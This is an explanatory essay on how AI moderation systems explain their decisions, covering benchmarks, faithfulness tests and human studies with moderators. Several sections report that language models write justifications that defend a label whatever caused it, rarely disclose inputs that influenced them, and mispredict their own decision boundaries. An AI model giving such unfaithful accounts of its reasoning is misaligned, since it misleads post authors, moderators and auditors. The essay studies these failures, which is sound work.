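A language model that moderates posts can generate a written reason for its decision, such as "The post calls immigrants parasites, which breaks the rule against attacking people for their origin." Most authors and moderators would find this easier to use than a score of +1.1 for "newcomers", because it includes a rule and an interpretation of the post. But the same model generates the reason, which can be fluent and fit the policy well while being wrong about why the post got its label, so it needs testing just as word scores do.

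### From a policy to a label and a reason

ModerationBench is a set of moderation tests that Majumdar and colleagues built from Bluesky posts. The prompt contains the platform's policy and one post, and the model returns the single label that fits best. The full policy has 177 rules: 11 label definitions, 88 rules on the principles behind them, and 78 on scope and exceptions. Bluesky does not publish the instructions its human moderators follow, so the researchers had another language model draft many of the detailed rules from the documentation of Hive, a commercial image classifier that Bluesky uses.

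The label closest to hate speech is "intolerance", which covers discrimination against protected groups, and the label closest to offensive language is "rude", which covers crude or disrespectful comments without a constructive purpose. For the example post, "these newcomers are parasites", the choice between them would again depend on who the newcomers are.

The model gives its reason only after it has chosen a label. A second prompt requests a justification of two or three sentences with exact quotations from the policy, and includes instructions not to describe the model's reasoning or any alternatives it considered. The answer can therefore explain why a post is intolerant, but not why it is intolerant rather than merely rude, which is what the person who wrote a borderline post would want to know.

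By the time the second prompt asks for a justification, the conversation contains the policy, the post and the label, which are enough for the model to defend the label whatever led to it. If someone secretly changed "intolerance" to "rude" before that prompt, the model could probably defend "rude" just as fluently. The justification may still be accurate, since the model can draw on the same internal computations that produced the label, but nothing in the procedure ensures that it is. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, two of the models in the experiment, also write out their reasoning before they answer. That reasoning can influence the label because it comes first, but the justification is a separate text.

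Developers also train specialised safety models to recognise harmful requests to chatbots and harmful replies. Meta's Llama Guard 4 was trained on a fixed list of harms, although a user can substitute another policy. Shieldstral, a small model released in 2026, takes a policy as input with every query. Majumdar and colleagues asked it ten questions about each post, one per harmful label, and took the label with the highest score if that score reached 0.5. In this set-up, the model gave scores that a platform could compare, but no written reasons.

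### How well do these models moderate?

ModerationBench has four groups of 1,000 posts, and the F1 scores below are for models that read the full policy:

| Posts | How the researchers chose them | Harmful, according to people | Gemma 4 | Gemini 3.5 | GPT-5.6 | Bluesky's own system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random from all posts | 2.7% | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Moderated | From posts that Bluesky had labelled, spread over nine labels | 83.7% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
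| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts most similar to the moderated ones | 34.6% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Safe | From verified organisations | 0% | none flagged | none flagged | none flagged | none flagged |

Two of the researchers labelled every post independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. They worked from written definitions and shared rules for difficult cases, but they were not professional moderators and judged each post without its thread. Most of their disagreements were about intolerance, rudeness and threats, the three labels that Bluesky leaves to human moderators.

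Some of these scores mean less than they seem to. The random group contains only about 27 harmful posts, so a few different decisions could change the models' ranking. In the moderated group, a program that flagged every post would also score 0.91. The near-moderated group is the most informative about the language models, though Bluesky scores zero there because of how the researchers chose the posts. All the scores measure only judgments of whether a post is harmful, so they do not show how well a model separates intolerance from rudeness.

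On random posts, detailed rules raised F1 by up to 25% and roughly halved the number of posts flagged. Giving Gemini 3.5 past decisions instead worked about as well, with an F1 of 0.59, if the examples were typical of their labels. But when the examples were the past posts most similar to the new one, the models wrongly flagged 28.7% of harmless random posts on average, compared with 13.6% for typical examples. Many of these posts were wrongly labelled "rude".

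The safety models did worse than the general models they were built on. With the Bluesky policy, Llama Guard 4 scored 0.24 on random posts, while its general counterpart scored 0.44. Shieldstral scored 0.13, while its counterpart scored 0.35, and Shieldstral flagged a third of the random posts.

### Which rules do the models cite?

Majumdar and colleagues asked the models for justifications on the moderated posts, where they agreed least about labels. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 each cited about half of the 177 rules, and 40% of the rules appeared in neither model's justifications. The rank correlation between how often the two models cited each rule was 0.82 when they chose the same label and 0.58 when they chose different labels. For Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5, it fell from 0.87 to 0.48.

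The models may have quoted different rules only because they chose different labels. The prompt asked for text that supported the chosen label, so a model that had labelled a post "rude" would naturally quote the definition of "rude", even if that definition had played no part in the choice. The different quotations therefore don't show that the models disagreed because they relied on different rules. The correlations also describe totals over many posts, so two models could score well without citing the same rules for the same posts.

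One post directed the same crude insult at Christ and at its readers. Gemma 4 labelled it "intolerant" because it targeted Christian sentiments, and Qwen3.5 labelled it "rude" because of the language. Both definitions fit, so each model could support its label from the policy. When Gemma 4 labelled a post "rude" and Qwen3.5 labelled it "safe", Gemma 4 more often quoted the definition of "rude" and Qwen3.5 more often quoted the exceptions, which protect harsh but substantive criticism.

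Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision and, separately, which had found better support in the policy for its own decision. They could also answer "both" or "neither". They agreed only a little more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.27 for decisions and 0.25 for policy support. The results varied with the labels:

- Where Gemma 4 chose "sexual" and Qwen3.5 chose "porn", the annotators preferred Gemma 4's decision in 89% of cases and its policy support in 79%.
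- Where Gemma 4 chose "figurative", the label for sexual cartoons, and Qwen3.5 chose "porn", the figures were 62% and 65%.
- Where one model chose "rude" and the other "safe", the annotators agreed with each other about the better policy support in 60% of cases, but about the better decision in only 40%.

In at least a fifth of the rude-or-safe cases, the annotators agreed on which justification had better support but not on which decision was better, so a well-supported justification is weak evidence that the label is right.

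The experiment did not test whether the cited rules caused the decisions, which would require removing a rule from the prompt and running the post again. Majumdar and colleagues did run the models with whole parts of the policy left out, and about 95% of flagging decisions on random posts stayed the same in every run. This is unsurprising because most of those posts were plainly harmless, but it suggests that a model could easily cite a rule to justify a decision it would have made without that rule. Removing one rule at a time would be a better test, though it could miss a rule that matters if another rule covers the same content.

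### "This would have been allowed if..."

A language model can easily complete the sentence "This post would have been allowed if...", but the completion is a prediction of how the model would treat a different post. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested such predictions in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, using three tasks unrelated to moderation. The models used a person's age and education to judge whether the person earned more than $50,000, four facts about a house to judge whether it cost more than $1.5 million, and four facts about a patient to judge whether the patient had heart disease.

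Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs. The researchers could therefore run a model on all of them and find the smallest change that would reverse any of its answers, which is impossible for posts because there are far too many ways to edit a sentence. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Each model answered and then suggested a changed input that would have led it to the opposite answer. The researchers ran that input in a new conversation. If the answer did change, they measured how far the suggestion had overshot:

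excess distance = size of the suggested change − size of the smallest change that works

On this scale, 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the data. The results for o3 were:

| | Asked for any change that works | Asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions that reversed the answer | 100% | about 40% |
| Average excess distance (income, houses, heart disease) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |
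| Suggestions that were the smallest possible change | 4%, 0%, 0% | 26%, 24%, 18% |

The other models showed the same trade-off. On the income task, the average share of suggestions that worked fell from 97% to 36% when the prompt asked for the smallest change. Without that request, the models often suggested extreme changes. In 46% of the cases where o3 had to make a house expensive enough, it proposed the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet.

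The reasoning models could compare distances almost perfectly, so difficulty measuring distances does not explain the failures. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before answering. None contained an explicit attempt to predict the model's own answer, and they often referred to some other model's decision boundary. Instructing the model to predict its own answers step by step raised the share of working suggestions only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

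In moderation, an excessive change might be "this would have been allowed if you had welcomed the newcomers", which is true but doesn't help the author see where the line is. A change that is too small might be "if you had written 'pests' instead of 'parasites'". The invented classifier from earlier sections would still label that version hate, so an author who trusted the advice could lose a second post. These models are now old, and results on tables of numbers may not carry over to posts, but checking a suggestion takes little compute in any case. The system can run the suggested post in a new conversation and discard the suggestion if the label stays the same. A suggestion that passes is an ordinary counterfactual explanation, with the usual problem of choosing among many possible edits.

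### Scoring explanations of hate speech

Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, propose an automatic score for explanations of why a post is or is not hateful. It is the average of four parts, each between 0 and 1:

- The conclusion score is 1 if the explanation states whether the post is hateful.
- The quotation score measures how much the probability of "hateful" changes when a program masks the words that the explanation quotes. If the label is "not hateful", the score is 1 minus that change. Quoting nothing, or the entire post, scores 0.
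- The target score is 1 if the explanation names a group on a list of protected groups and connects it with the hateful content.
- The consistency score is 1 if the other parts fit the label. For "hateful", this requires a quotation score of at least 0.3 and a target score of 1.

Hu and Lee tested seven models, all now outdated, on six datasets in English, Chinese and Korean. Four of the models did as follows on HateCheck:

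| Model | Accuracy | Quotation | Target | Consistency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.922 | 0.813 | 0.889 | 0.900 | 0.901 |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.927 | 0.751 | 0.858 | 0.796 | 0.850 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.851 | 0.334 | 0.907 | 0.667 | 0.727 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.853 | 0.156 | 0.807 | 0.240 | 0.551 |

Mistral-7B classified 85% of the sentences correctly and usually named a target group, but the words it quoted had little effect on its decisions. This doesn't show in an overall score, because nearly every explanation gets full marks for stating a conclusion. Only the quotation score measures faithfulness, so it needs to be read separately.

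The consistency check also has weaknesses near a decision boundary. Deleting "newcomers" from the example post reverses the decision, but an explanation that quoted the word would fail the check because the probability of hate changes by only 0.252. The score doesn't distinguish increases from decreases in that probability, so an explanation would get credit for citing a word as evidence of hate even if masking the word made the post look more hateful.

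The printed formulas seem to conflict for posts labelled "not hateful", because a good quotation score is close to 1 but the consistency check requires a score below 0.3. GPT-4o's averages on HASOC, another of the datasets, cannot all come from these formulas, so the software probably uses a different rule.

The target score would work poorly for the example post. If the list of protected groups includes immigrants, an explanation that labels the newcomers as immigrants without justification would pass. An explanation that describes the target as unclear would be more accurate but might fail.

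Three annotators checked 600 of GPT-4o's explanations. They agreed with the automatic quotation and target scores about as well as they agreed with each other, but they could only guess whether a quotation had influenced the model. When a model's label differed from the dataset's, annotators preferred the model's label 75% of the time if its explanation scored above 0.5, and the dataset's label 77% of the time if it did not. Hu and Lee suggest that high scores can indicate mistakes in the dataset. But the annotators had seen the explanations, so good explanations may simply have persuaded them.

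Another way to judge explanations is with a reward model, a program trained to predict which outputs people will prefer. In *HARM*, Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026) warn that general-purpose reward models are poorly suited to this task. They had language models write 370,788 explanations of offensive and harmless posts. The models wrote some explanations from the post alone and others from the post plus annotators' notes on whether it was offensive, whom it targeted and which stereotype it used. People tended to prefer the explanations written with notes, though not consistently, but the reward models gave them lower scores. Vecchi and colleagues attribute this to safety training that penalises any mention of offensive stereotypes. A platform that used such a model to select explanations might tell the person who wrote the example post that it was "disrespectful" without mentioning that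 it compares people to parasites.

### Does a model disclose what influenced it?

A moderation prompt may include user reports, an earlier classifier's label or similar past cases along with the policy and the post. Any of these extra inputs might change the decision on a borderline post. The post's author would want to know, for example, if the model labeled it hateful only because three users had reported it.

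Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether eleven frontier models disclose such influences when they answer general-knowledge questions. A user suggested an answer, and the model had to end its reply by naming any supplied information on which its answer depended. To find out whether the suggestion had mattered, the researchers asked the same question four times without it. If the model had given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in these four runs, they counted the suggestion as influential. If it gave that answer at least three times anyway, or had not adopted the suggestion at all, they counted it as not influential. They then calculated:

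balanced accuracy = (share of influential suggestions disclosed + share of other suggestions not credited) / 2

The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, where random guessing scores 0.50. Nine of them disclosed only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that had influenced their decisions. GPT-5 mini disclosed 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 disclosed 55% of the influential suggestions and credited 23% of the others.

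Training can improve this. Zhou and colleagues trained smaller models on their own answers, after correcting only the closing statement to match what the repeated runs had shown. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86. Training it to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning worked less well. It then scored 0.74 in the reasoning but still 0.50 in the final answer, which is the part a user reads.

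The gains were smallest where a moderation team might need them most. For information in the system prompt, the standing instructions where a platform might put its policy, Qwen3-8B improved only from 0.62 to 0.63. When a prompt contained two pieces of information that supported different answers, the model reached 0.75. Borderline posts often present this kind of conflict, with one rule or fact favouring each label. A platform can test the influence of user reports without relying on disclosure, by running the post several times with and without them in the prompt and seeing whether the label changes.

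### Does the same post get the same answer twice?

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. Suppose a model gave the example post the same probabilities as the classifier in the first section, with "hate" just ahead of "offensive". With random choice, two runs would assign different labels about 52% of the time, and each could include a confident reason for its label. At a temperature of zero, which Majumdar and colleagues used for the open models, the label would be "hate" every time, apart from rounding errors. This setting makes decisions consistent but hides how close they are.

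Mayne and colleagues measured something similar on the income task. They gave 50 differently worded versions of the prompt to Llama 3.3 70B at a temperature of 1. Its answers were steady for most inputs and varied only in a narrow band around the decision boundary. This fits what one would expect for borderline posts, although the experiment varied the wording as well as the random sampling.

A system's reasons can vary even when its overall accuracy does not. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) describes a moderation system developed at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. A language model first condenses a post into quoted evidence, a main claim and a few other fields. A program then finds the 16 most similar past cases and counts the label of each one that is similar enough as a vote. The researchers ran the first step five times on each of 5,000 posts about hostility between men and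 women. With GPT-6.1-sol, the five most similar cases changed between runs for 11.6% of the safe posts and 7.6% of the harmful ones. With Qwen-3.8-Max, they changed for 22.6% and 17.5%.

Precision and recall hardly changed between runs, so a platform that monitored only accuracy would not notice that the precedents it could show to authors were changing. Lu and colleagues trained their own model for the first step, and it led to the same five cases every time. They did not report how many individual labels changed with the other models.

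A moderation team can look for near ties by having the model classify the same post repeatedly at a temperature of 1. Eleven labels of "hate" and nine of "offensive" in 20 runs would be a clear warning. When the true share is near one half, an estimate from 20 runs is typically off by about 11 percentage points, so it can distinguish a near tie from a clear case, but not a probability of 52% from one of 60%.

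### Written reasons compared with word scores

Contrastive attributions have an advantage in faithfulness over written reasons. A program computes them from the model's scores, so even an inaccurate attribution depends on what the model did, whereas a model can write a reason from the policy and the label alone. The precedents in Lu and colleagues' system fall in between. Their votes decide the label, so a list of them accurately records the last step, and a count of nine to seven shows that the decision was close. But the list does not explain why the program treated those cases as similar to the post.

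Written reasons can answer a wider range of questions. A post's author can ask why the model did not treat it as satire, even if satire is not one of the model's labels. The prompt has to allow such questions, and the prompt in ModerationBench did not. The reply also has to be checked against the model's behaviour.

None of these experiments compared how stable the two kinds of explanation are on nearly tied posts, but there is reason to expect written explanations to change more. When "leeches" replaced "parasites" in the example post, the label flipped while the hate-minus-offensive scores hardly moved. A model that writes its reason to defend the chosen label would probably have written a justification for the hate label before the swap and one against it after.

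A written reason is also easier to act on, whether or not it is true. Someone told that their post "attacks immigrants" knows to reply that the newcomers it mentions had just joined a gaming forum. But if the classification depended on something else, such as user reports, their appeal addresses a point that made no difference.

A moderation team could combine the two by asking the model to name the closest alternative label and then testing the predictions that its reason implies. Suppose the model writes that the example post is hateful rather than merely offensive because "newcomers" means immigrants, and cites the rule on protected groups. The team can check whether "newcomers" has the highest contrastive score, whether replacing it with "newcomers to our forum" changes the label to offensive, and whether removing the cited rule from the prompt changes the label. If the first two predictions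 hold and the third does not, the moderator can use what the model wrote about the post but should not tell the person who posted it that the rule decided the case.

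## Do explanations help moderators and users with borderline posts?

Even a faithful and stable explanation may not help anyone make a better decision, and only experiments with people can show whether it does. Yin and Neubig ran such an experiment to compare contrastive and ordinary explanations, but their participants predicted a language model's output rather than moderating posts.

### Predicting what a model chose

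Ten graduate students in machine learning read the beginnings of sentences and guessed which of two words GPT-2 had favoured as the next one. Half of the 20 word pairs tested points of grammar, and the other half were words that GPT-2 itself often confused. Each student judged 400 sentences, for a total of 4,000 responses, either without an explanation or with word scores from one of four methods. Yin and Neubig picked the sentences so that GPT-2 was right half the time. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses and the percentage of explanations that students found useful:

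| Explanation | All sentences | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong | Found useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 74.5 | 48.3 | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0 | 78.3 | 49.8 | 62.1 |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6 | 79.0 | 52.3 | 63.9 |
| Erasure | 63.1 | 79.0 | 47.3 | 46.5 |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6 | 77.0 | 52.3 | 64.9 |

Contrast raised students' accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points for each explanation method. Yin and Neubig report that this small improvement is statistically significant once they account for differences between students and word pairs. With about 800 responses per condition, contrastive gradient × input produced 13 more correct answers than the ordinary version. Simply comparing the two percentages would not rule out chance.

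When GPT-2 was wrong, the students guessed its choice about as well as chance with every kind of explanation. They probably tended to pick the word that made more sense, which works only if the model does the same. This is discouraging for moderation, where an explanation is most valuable when it reveals that the classifier chose the wrong label. Moderators also have a different task, because they already know the label and must decide whether it is right. The experiment suggests that people learn slightly more about a model's choice from contrastive explanations, but it is not evidence that moderators would make better decisions with them.

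Satisfaction is a poor substitute for accuracy, as the last column shows. Students found contrastive erasure useful far more often than ordinary erasure, but their guesses were only 1.5 points more accurate with it.

### Faster decisions and more accurate ones

Experiments on moderation have mostly tested explanations that aren't contrastive. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, asked 25 professional moderators at Snapchat to judge 2,400 posts each. They saw a third of the posts alone, a third with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with tags on the relevant words. One of the paper's examples, "immigrants are parasites", is almost identical to the example post, "these newcomers are parasites". The tags in the paper's version mark "immigrants" as the target and as a protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising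 comparison.

The tags saved an average of 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, without a significant change in accuracy. Over 800 posts, that is about 18 minutes of a four-hour job. The policy rule made no difference to speed or accuracy. Nine moderators were significantly faster with tags and three were slower. All three slower moderators had started with the tagged posts and may still have been getting used to the material.

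In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the tags. When they were given only the rule, 80% read it only when in doubt, and 12% ignored it. So moderators do look for help with difficult posts, but a rule they already know helps them little. Calabrese and colleagues did not report separate results for difficult posts, where tags could even do harm. Tagging "newcomers" as a protected characteristic would present that as settled, when it is the one thing a moderator of the example post needs to find out.

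The tags were also better than software could produce at the time, when the best available tagging model had an F1 score of 0.53. They came from human annotators, though the researchers deliberately made 10% of them wrong and added another 10% of posts that broke no rule.

By contrast, *Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) found that, among 100 crowd workers, highlighting words that expressed hostile intent, such as a threat or an insult, raised accuracy from 67% to 79%. It also raised the average time per post from 27 to 33 seconds. With random highlights, workers took 38 seconds and were 66% accurate. Highlighting the names of groups raised accuracy only to 68%, so the benefit came from marking the right words.

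Highlights made professionals faster and crowd workers more accurate, perhaps because the two groups differed in experience. The professionals already knew how to judge the posts and could use the tags to find the important words, whereas the crowd workers had more to learn from the tags. In both experiments, participants judged whether a post was hateful, so the insult was often the deciding word. The group's name may matter more when the choice is between hateful and offensive.

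Carvallo and colleagues also showed some participants the classifier's probability and others a random one. Participants rated how certain the classifier seemed at 3.08 out of 5 with the real probabilities and 3.12 with the random ones. Their accuracy was 71% with the real probabilities and 67% with the random ones. If a platform tells its moderators that the classifier was only 52.5% sure, it therefore can't assume that they will treat the figure as a warning.

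These experiments measured how well highlights help people read a post, not how well they explain a classifier's decision. Carvallo and colleagues took their highlights from a separate tagging model trained on labels from GPT-4o. An attribution that is faithful to the classifier may highlight words that don't help a moderator read the post.

### Posts that classifiers find hard

Two experiments focused on posts that were difficult for a classifier. In *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023), 454 crowd workers judged ten easy posts, ten toxic posts that a classifier had missed, and ten harmless posts that it had wrongly flagged. For each post, they chose one of four actions, ranging from allowing it to blocking it. Some workers saw a sentence explaining what stereotype the post implied or why it was harmless.

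Explanations written by the researchers raised participants' accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the hard toxic posts and 7.7 points on the hard harmless ones. Explanations from GPT-3.5, a 2022 language model, raised it by only 2.4 points on the hard toxic posts. Only 60% of GPT-3.5's explanations for those posts were correct. For one subtly toxic post, its explanation described the statement as harmless. Only 39.8% of participants who saw this explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation.

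The explanations added 4 to 5 seconds to a median time of 10.6 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also tried naming only the targeted group, in a word or two. People took just as long, were no more accurate, and were more likely to call the task mentally demanding (56%, compared with 41% for full explanations). A contrastive attribution that highlights only "newcomers" might have the same drawback, because it identifies the group without showing why it matters.

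These posts were hard for the classifier, but Zhang and colleagues kept only those whose correct label they considered unambiguous. Their results therefore suggest that a good explanation can help people notice a meaning they missed, but do not show that it helps when the meaning itself is unclear.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, came closer to testing posts with nearly tied scores. They used the 12 tweets that a RoBERTa classifier had labelled as anti-Asian hate with the lowest confidence. Six of these were hateful according to the dataset's labels, and six were not. The 283 crowd workers saw each tweet with no explanation, with words highlighted by LIME, or with a counterfactual explanation.

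Participants labelled an average of 47.6% of the tweets correctly with highlights and 46.5% with counterfactuals, so both groups did slightly worse than a coin toss. Nguyen and colleagues report that highlights were significantly better, but their figures are inconsistent. The difference is about an eighth of a tweet per person, and dividing it by the spread of the scores gives an effect size of about 0.10, while the paper reports 0.34. Participants were not significantly more accurate with either kind of explanation than with none. The low accuracy may also mean that many participants disagreed with the dataset's labels.

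The effects on the participants are more informative. They rated six negative feelings on five-point scales before and after the task. The total rose by an average of 3.4 points without an explanation but by only 1.7 with highlights, perhaps because people could look at a few words without taking in the whole insult. Among those who saw counterfactuals, it rose by 4.1 points for Asian participants and 1.7 for others. Asian participants in this group were also faster, so a platform that gave such posts to the fastest moderators to save money could be giving them to the people they hurt most.

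Agreement with biased statements about China and Chinese people also rose more after counterfactuals than without explanations. One counterfactual removed only a hashtag from a tweet that called Chinese people cowards. The classifier no longer labelled the tweet as hate, so a reader might have concluded that the insult was acceptable. The researchers wrote the counterfactuals by hand because ChatGPT changed the tweets too much and an older program produced distorted ones. Better software might therefore not solve this problem, which comes from presenting a classifier's mistake as a guide to what is allowed.

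### Explanations that change people's minds

An explanation can also persuade people of the wrong answer. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023) used 100 tweets from HateXplain that annotators had labelled hateful or normal. The three original annotators had split two to one on half of them. GPT-3 generated one explanation of why each tweet was hateful and another of why it was not. For a tweet about banning Nazis, the first explanation was that the tweet made light of Nazism, and the second was that it merely suggested a ban.

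In all, 2,400 people took part in the survey. Their average ratings, from 1 for not hateful to 5 for hateful, were:

| Explanation | Tweets labelled normal | Tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why the tweet is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both, short version | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Both, step-by-step version | 3.13 | 4.11 |

For the normal tweets, reversing the explanation's argument changed the average rating by 0.91. Without explanations, the average ratings of normal and hateful tweets differed by only 0.80. The choice of explanation could therefore affect ratings more than the kind of tweet. The prompt specified which side GPT-3 should argue, so the explanations were not of its own decisions, but a model that generates arguments for its own wrong label could have the same effect.

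Wang and colleagues say that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets, but this probably overstates the effect. They counted a tweet as misclassified when the majority of three readers who saw an explanation gave a different label from three other readers who saw none. Some labels would have differed anyway, especially on tweets that people disagree about. A second group without explanations would have shown how many.

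Agreement with a suggested label can be an equally misleading measure of success. In *Exploring Intensities of Hate Speech on Social Media*, Geleta, Eckelt and colleagues asked 40 volunteers to accept or correct labels for English and German posts. Agreement on German posts was highest, at 76%, when a dashboard highlighted words to explain the classifier's label. On English posts, it was highest for labels that a person had revised. But the models correctly distinguished hate from other posts only 68% to 72% of the time, and correctly classified its severity only 38% to 48% of the time. Higher agreement may therefore mean that people accepted more mistakes.

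### What moderators, authors and auditors need

A moderator needs to know what to check. In the example post, that is who the "newcomers" are. The hate-minus-offensive scores point to that word, but the moderator also needs the conversation, the two definitions and a warning that the scores are nearly tied.

The author of a deleted post needs to know which rule the platform applied, how it interpreted the post and what would change the decision. An explanation that helps an author appeal may differ from one that helps a moderator decide quickly, so the platform should test each use separately.

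The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, requires independent audits of platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026, *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*). An auditor has to judge the whole system, and a persuasive explanation of one deletion is little evidence of whether the platform treats groups equally. The auditor would need the margins, labels and appeal results for many posts, and access to the exact version of the model that made the decisions. With these, the auditor could swap group names, repeat decisions and check how often human reviewers overturn nearly tied decisions.

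### What the law requires a platform to tell the author

Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets a minimum for what hosting services must tell users whose content they restrict. Its opening paragraph, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when services restrict content because they consider it illegal or against their terms. Restrictions include removing a post, disabling access to it and making it less visible. Deleting the example post would clearly count, and hiding it behind a warning screen probably would too, but placing a note beside it might not.

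The rest of the article specifies what the statement has to contain:

- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision, including, where relevant, whether it followed a user's report
- where applicable, how the platform used automated means, including whether they detected the post
- the law or the term of service that the platform relied on, and why it considers the post to violate it
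- how the user can challenge the decision

The statement must also be easy to understand, as precise as reasonably possible, and detailed enough for the user to appeal effectively. Article 17 does not require word scores or any particular method of explanation.

A word-level contrast could not meet these requirements alone. "Hate rather than offensive, because of 'newcomers'" does not identify the rule or explain why the post breaks it. The law requires the platform to explain why the post violates the rule it applied, so the natural foil is a post that does not violate that rule. The contrast with "offensive" helps only to explain the penalty, and only if the two labels carry different penalties.

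The contrast could still make a statement more specific. A notice for the example post might read: "We removed your post because we understood 'newcomers' to mean immigrants, and our hate speech rule forbids comparing people to parasites because of their origin. An automated system found the post and made the decision. If you meant another group, please tell us which." The notice would also need to explain how to appeal.

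The platform would have to check that the notice is true. A contrastive attribution cannot show that the classifier treated "newcomers" as meaning immigrants, but rerunning the classifier on the post with clearer words in place of "newcomers" would help test this. If a human moderator made the final decision, the notice should give the moderator's reason, even if the classifier flagged the post for a different one.

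### Should the platform show both sides?

Giving only one reason for a decision can hide how close it was. The obvious remedy is to present the best case for each label. In Wang and colleagues' survey, this kept average ratings close to those of people who saw no explanation, but readers may have moved in opposite directions and cancelled each other out in the average. Many labels still changed when the two arguments were short (about 75 words combined). Fewer changed with the step-by-step arguments, which averaged 173 words, but 69 of 300 readers did not scroll far enough to read them in full.

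Sekwenz and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2026 with 450 people in Germany who reported illegal posts on a simulated social network. Participants had to choose which provision of German law each post violated, such as the ban on incitement to crime or the ban on hate speech. One group got a single suggestion with a reason, another got arguments for and against several provisions, and a third got no help. Each participant in the two assisted groups reported two illegal posts, one with correct advice and one with deliberately wrong advice.

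When the advice was wrong, 74.0% of those who saw several arguments chose the right provision, compared with 46.0% of those who saw one suggestion. The benefit was largest when the wrong provision was closely related to the right one, the situation most like choosing between "hate" and "offensive". When the advice was correct, those who saw one suggestion did slightly better (86.7% compared with 82.0%), though this difference could be due to chance.

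Taking these figures at face value, one can work out when several arguments are worth showing. If the advice is wrong a share *e* of the time, then

accuracy with several arguments = 0.82 × (1 − *e*) + 0.74 × *e*

accuracy with one suggestion = 0.867 × (1 − *e*) + 0.46 × *e*

Several arguments and a single suggestion give equal accuracy when the classifier's error rate, *e*, is about 0.14. A good classifier might be wrong less often than that on confident decisions, in which case a single suggestion would be enough. For the example post, hate has 52.5% of the two labels' combined probability. If that probability is accurate and one of the two labels is right, *e* is 0.475, and accuracy would be about 78% with several arguments and about 67% with one suggestion. Moderators may respond differently from people reporting posts, but the calculation shows why two-sided explanations are most useful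 for near ties.

Seeing several arguments helped people choose the right category, but when the advice was correct they took longer, with a median of 236 seconds compared with 204 seconds for people who saw one suggestion. They did not write better reasons for their reports, and there is no sign that they became more lenient. When the wrong provision was too broad, 91.7% of them chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81.5% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

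Two-sided explanations can also make clear cases seem doubtful. Readers in Wang and colleagues' survey rated GPT-3's short arguments that hateful tweets were harmless at 2.35 out of 5 for soundness, compared with 3.70 for its arguments that they were hateful. A moderator who had to read a weak defence of every plainly hateful post would lose time and might occasionally believe it. For the example post, both arguments can be honest and short, because each fits one reading of "newcomers".

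### Or should a person decide?

Human review has the advantage that a reviewer can read the thread, check what the author meant by "newcomers" elsewhere, or ask them. The Digital Services Act already forbids all but the smallest platforms from deciding users' complaints by automated means alone. A platform could go further and send near ties to a person before it takes any action.

The review time depends on how many posts qualify. If 10,000 posts a day were nearly tied, and each took the 18 seconds that Snapchat's moderators spent on average, the reviews would take 50 hours a day. They would take longer if moderators also read the threads. The platform also has to decide whether posts stay up while they await review, and the reviewers have to read more abuse. A rule based on the margin would still miss posts that people disagree about but the classifier scores decisively.

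A reviewer who first sees the classifier's label and a single reason may also accept a wrong label, as often happened in Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment. Platforms could avoid this by asking for the reviewer's decision before showing the label, but they would lose any time that highlights save.

Adding reviewers helps little if moderators disagree. Suppose 60% of a platform's moderators would call the example post hate and 40% would call it offensive, even after reading the thread. One randomly chosen reviewer would label it offensive 40% of the time, and a majority of three would do so about 35% of the time, with three times as many reviews. The platform would do better to use such cases to clarify the policy, for example by stating whether an ambiguous word for a group counts as naming a protected group.
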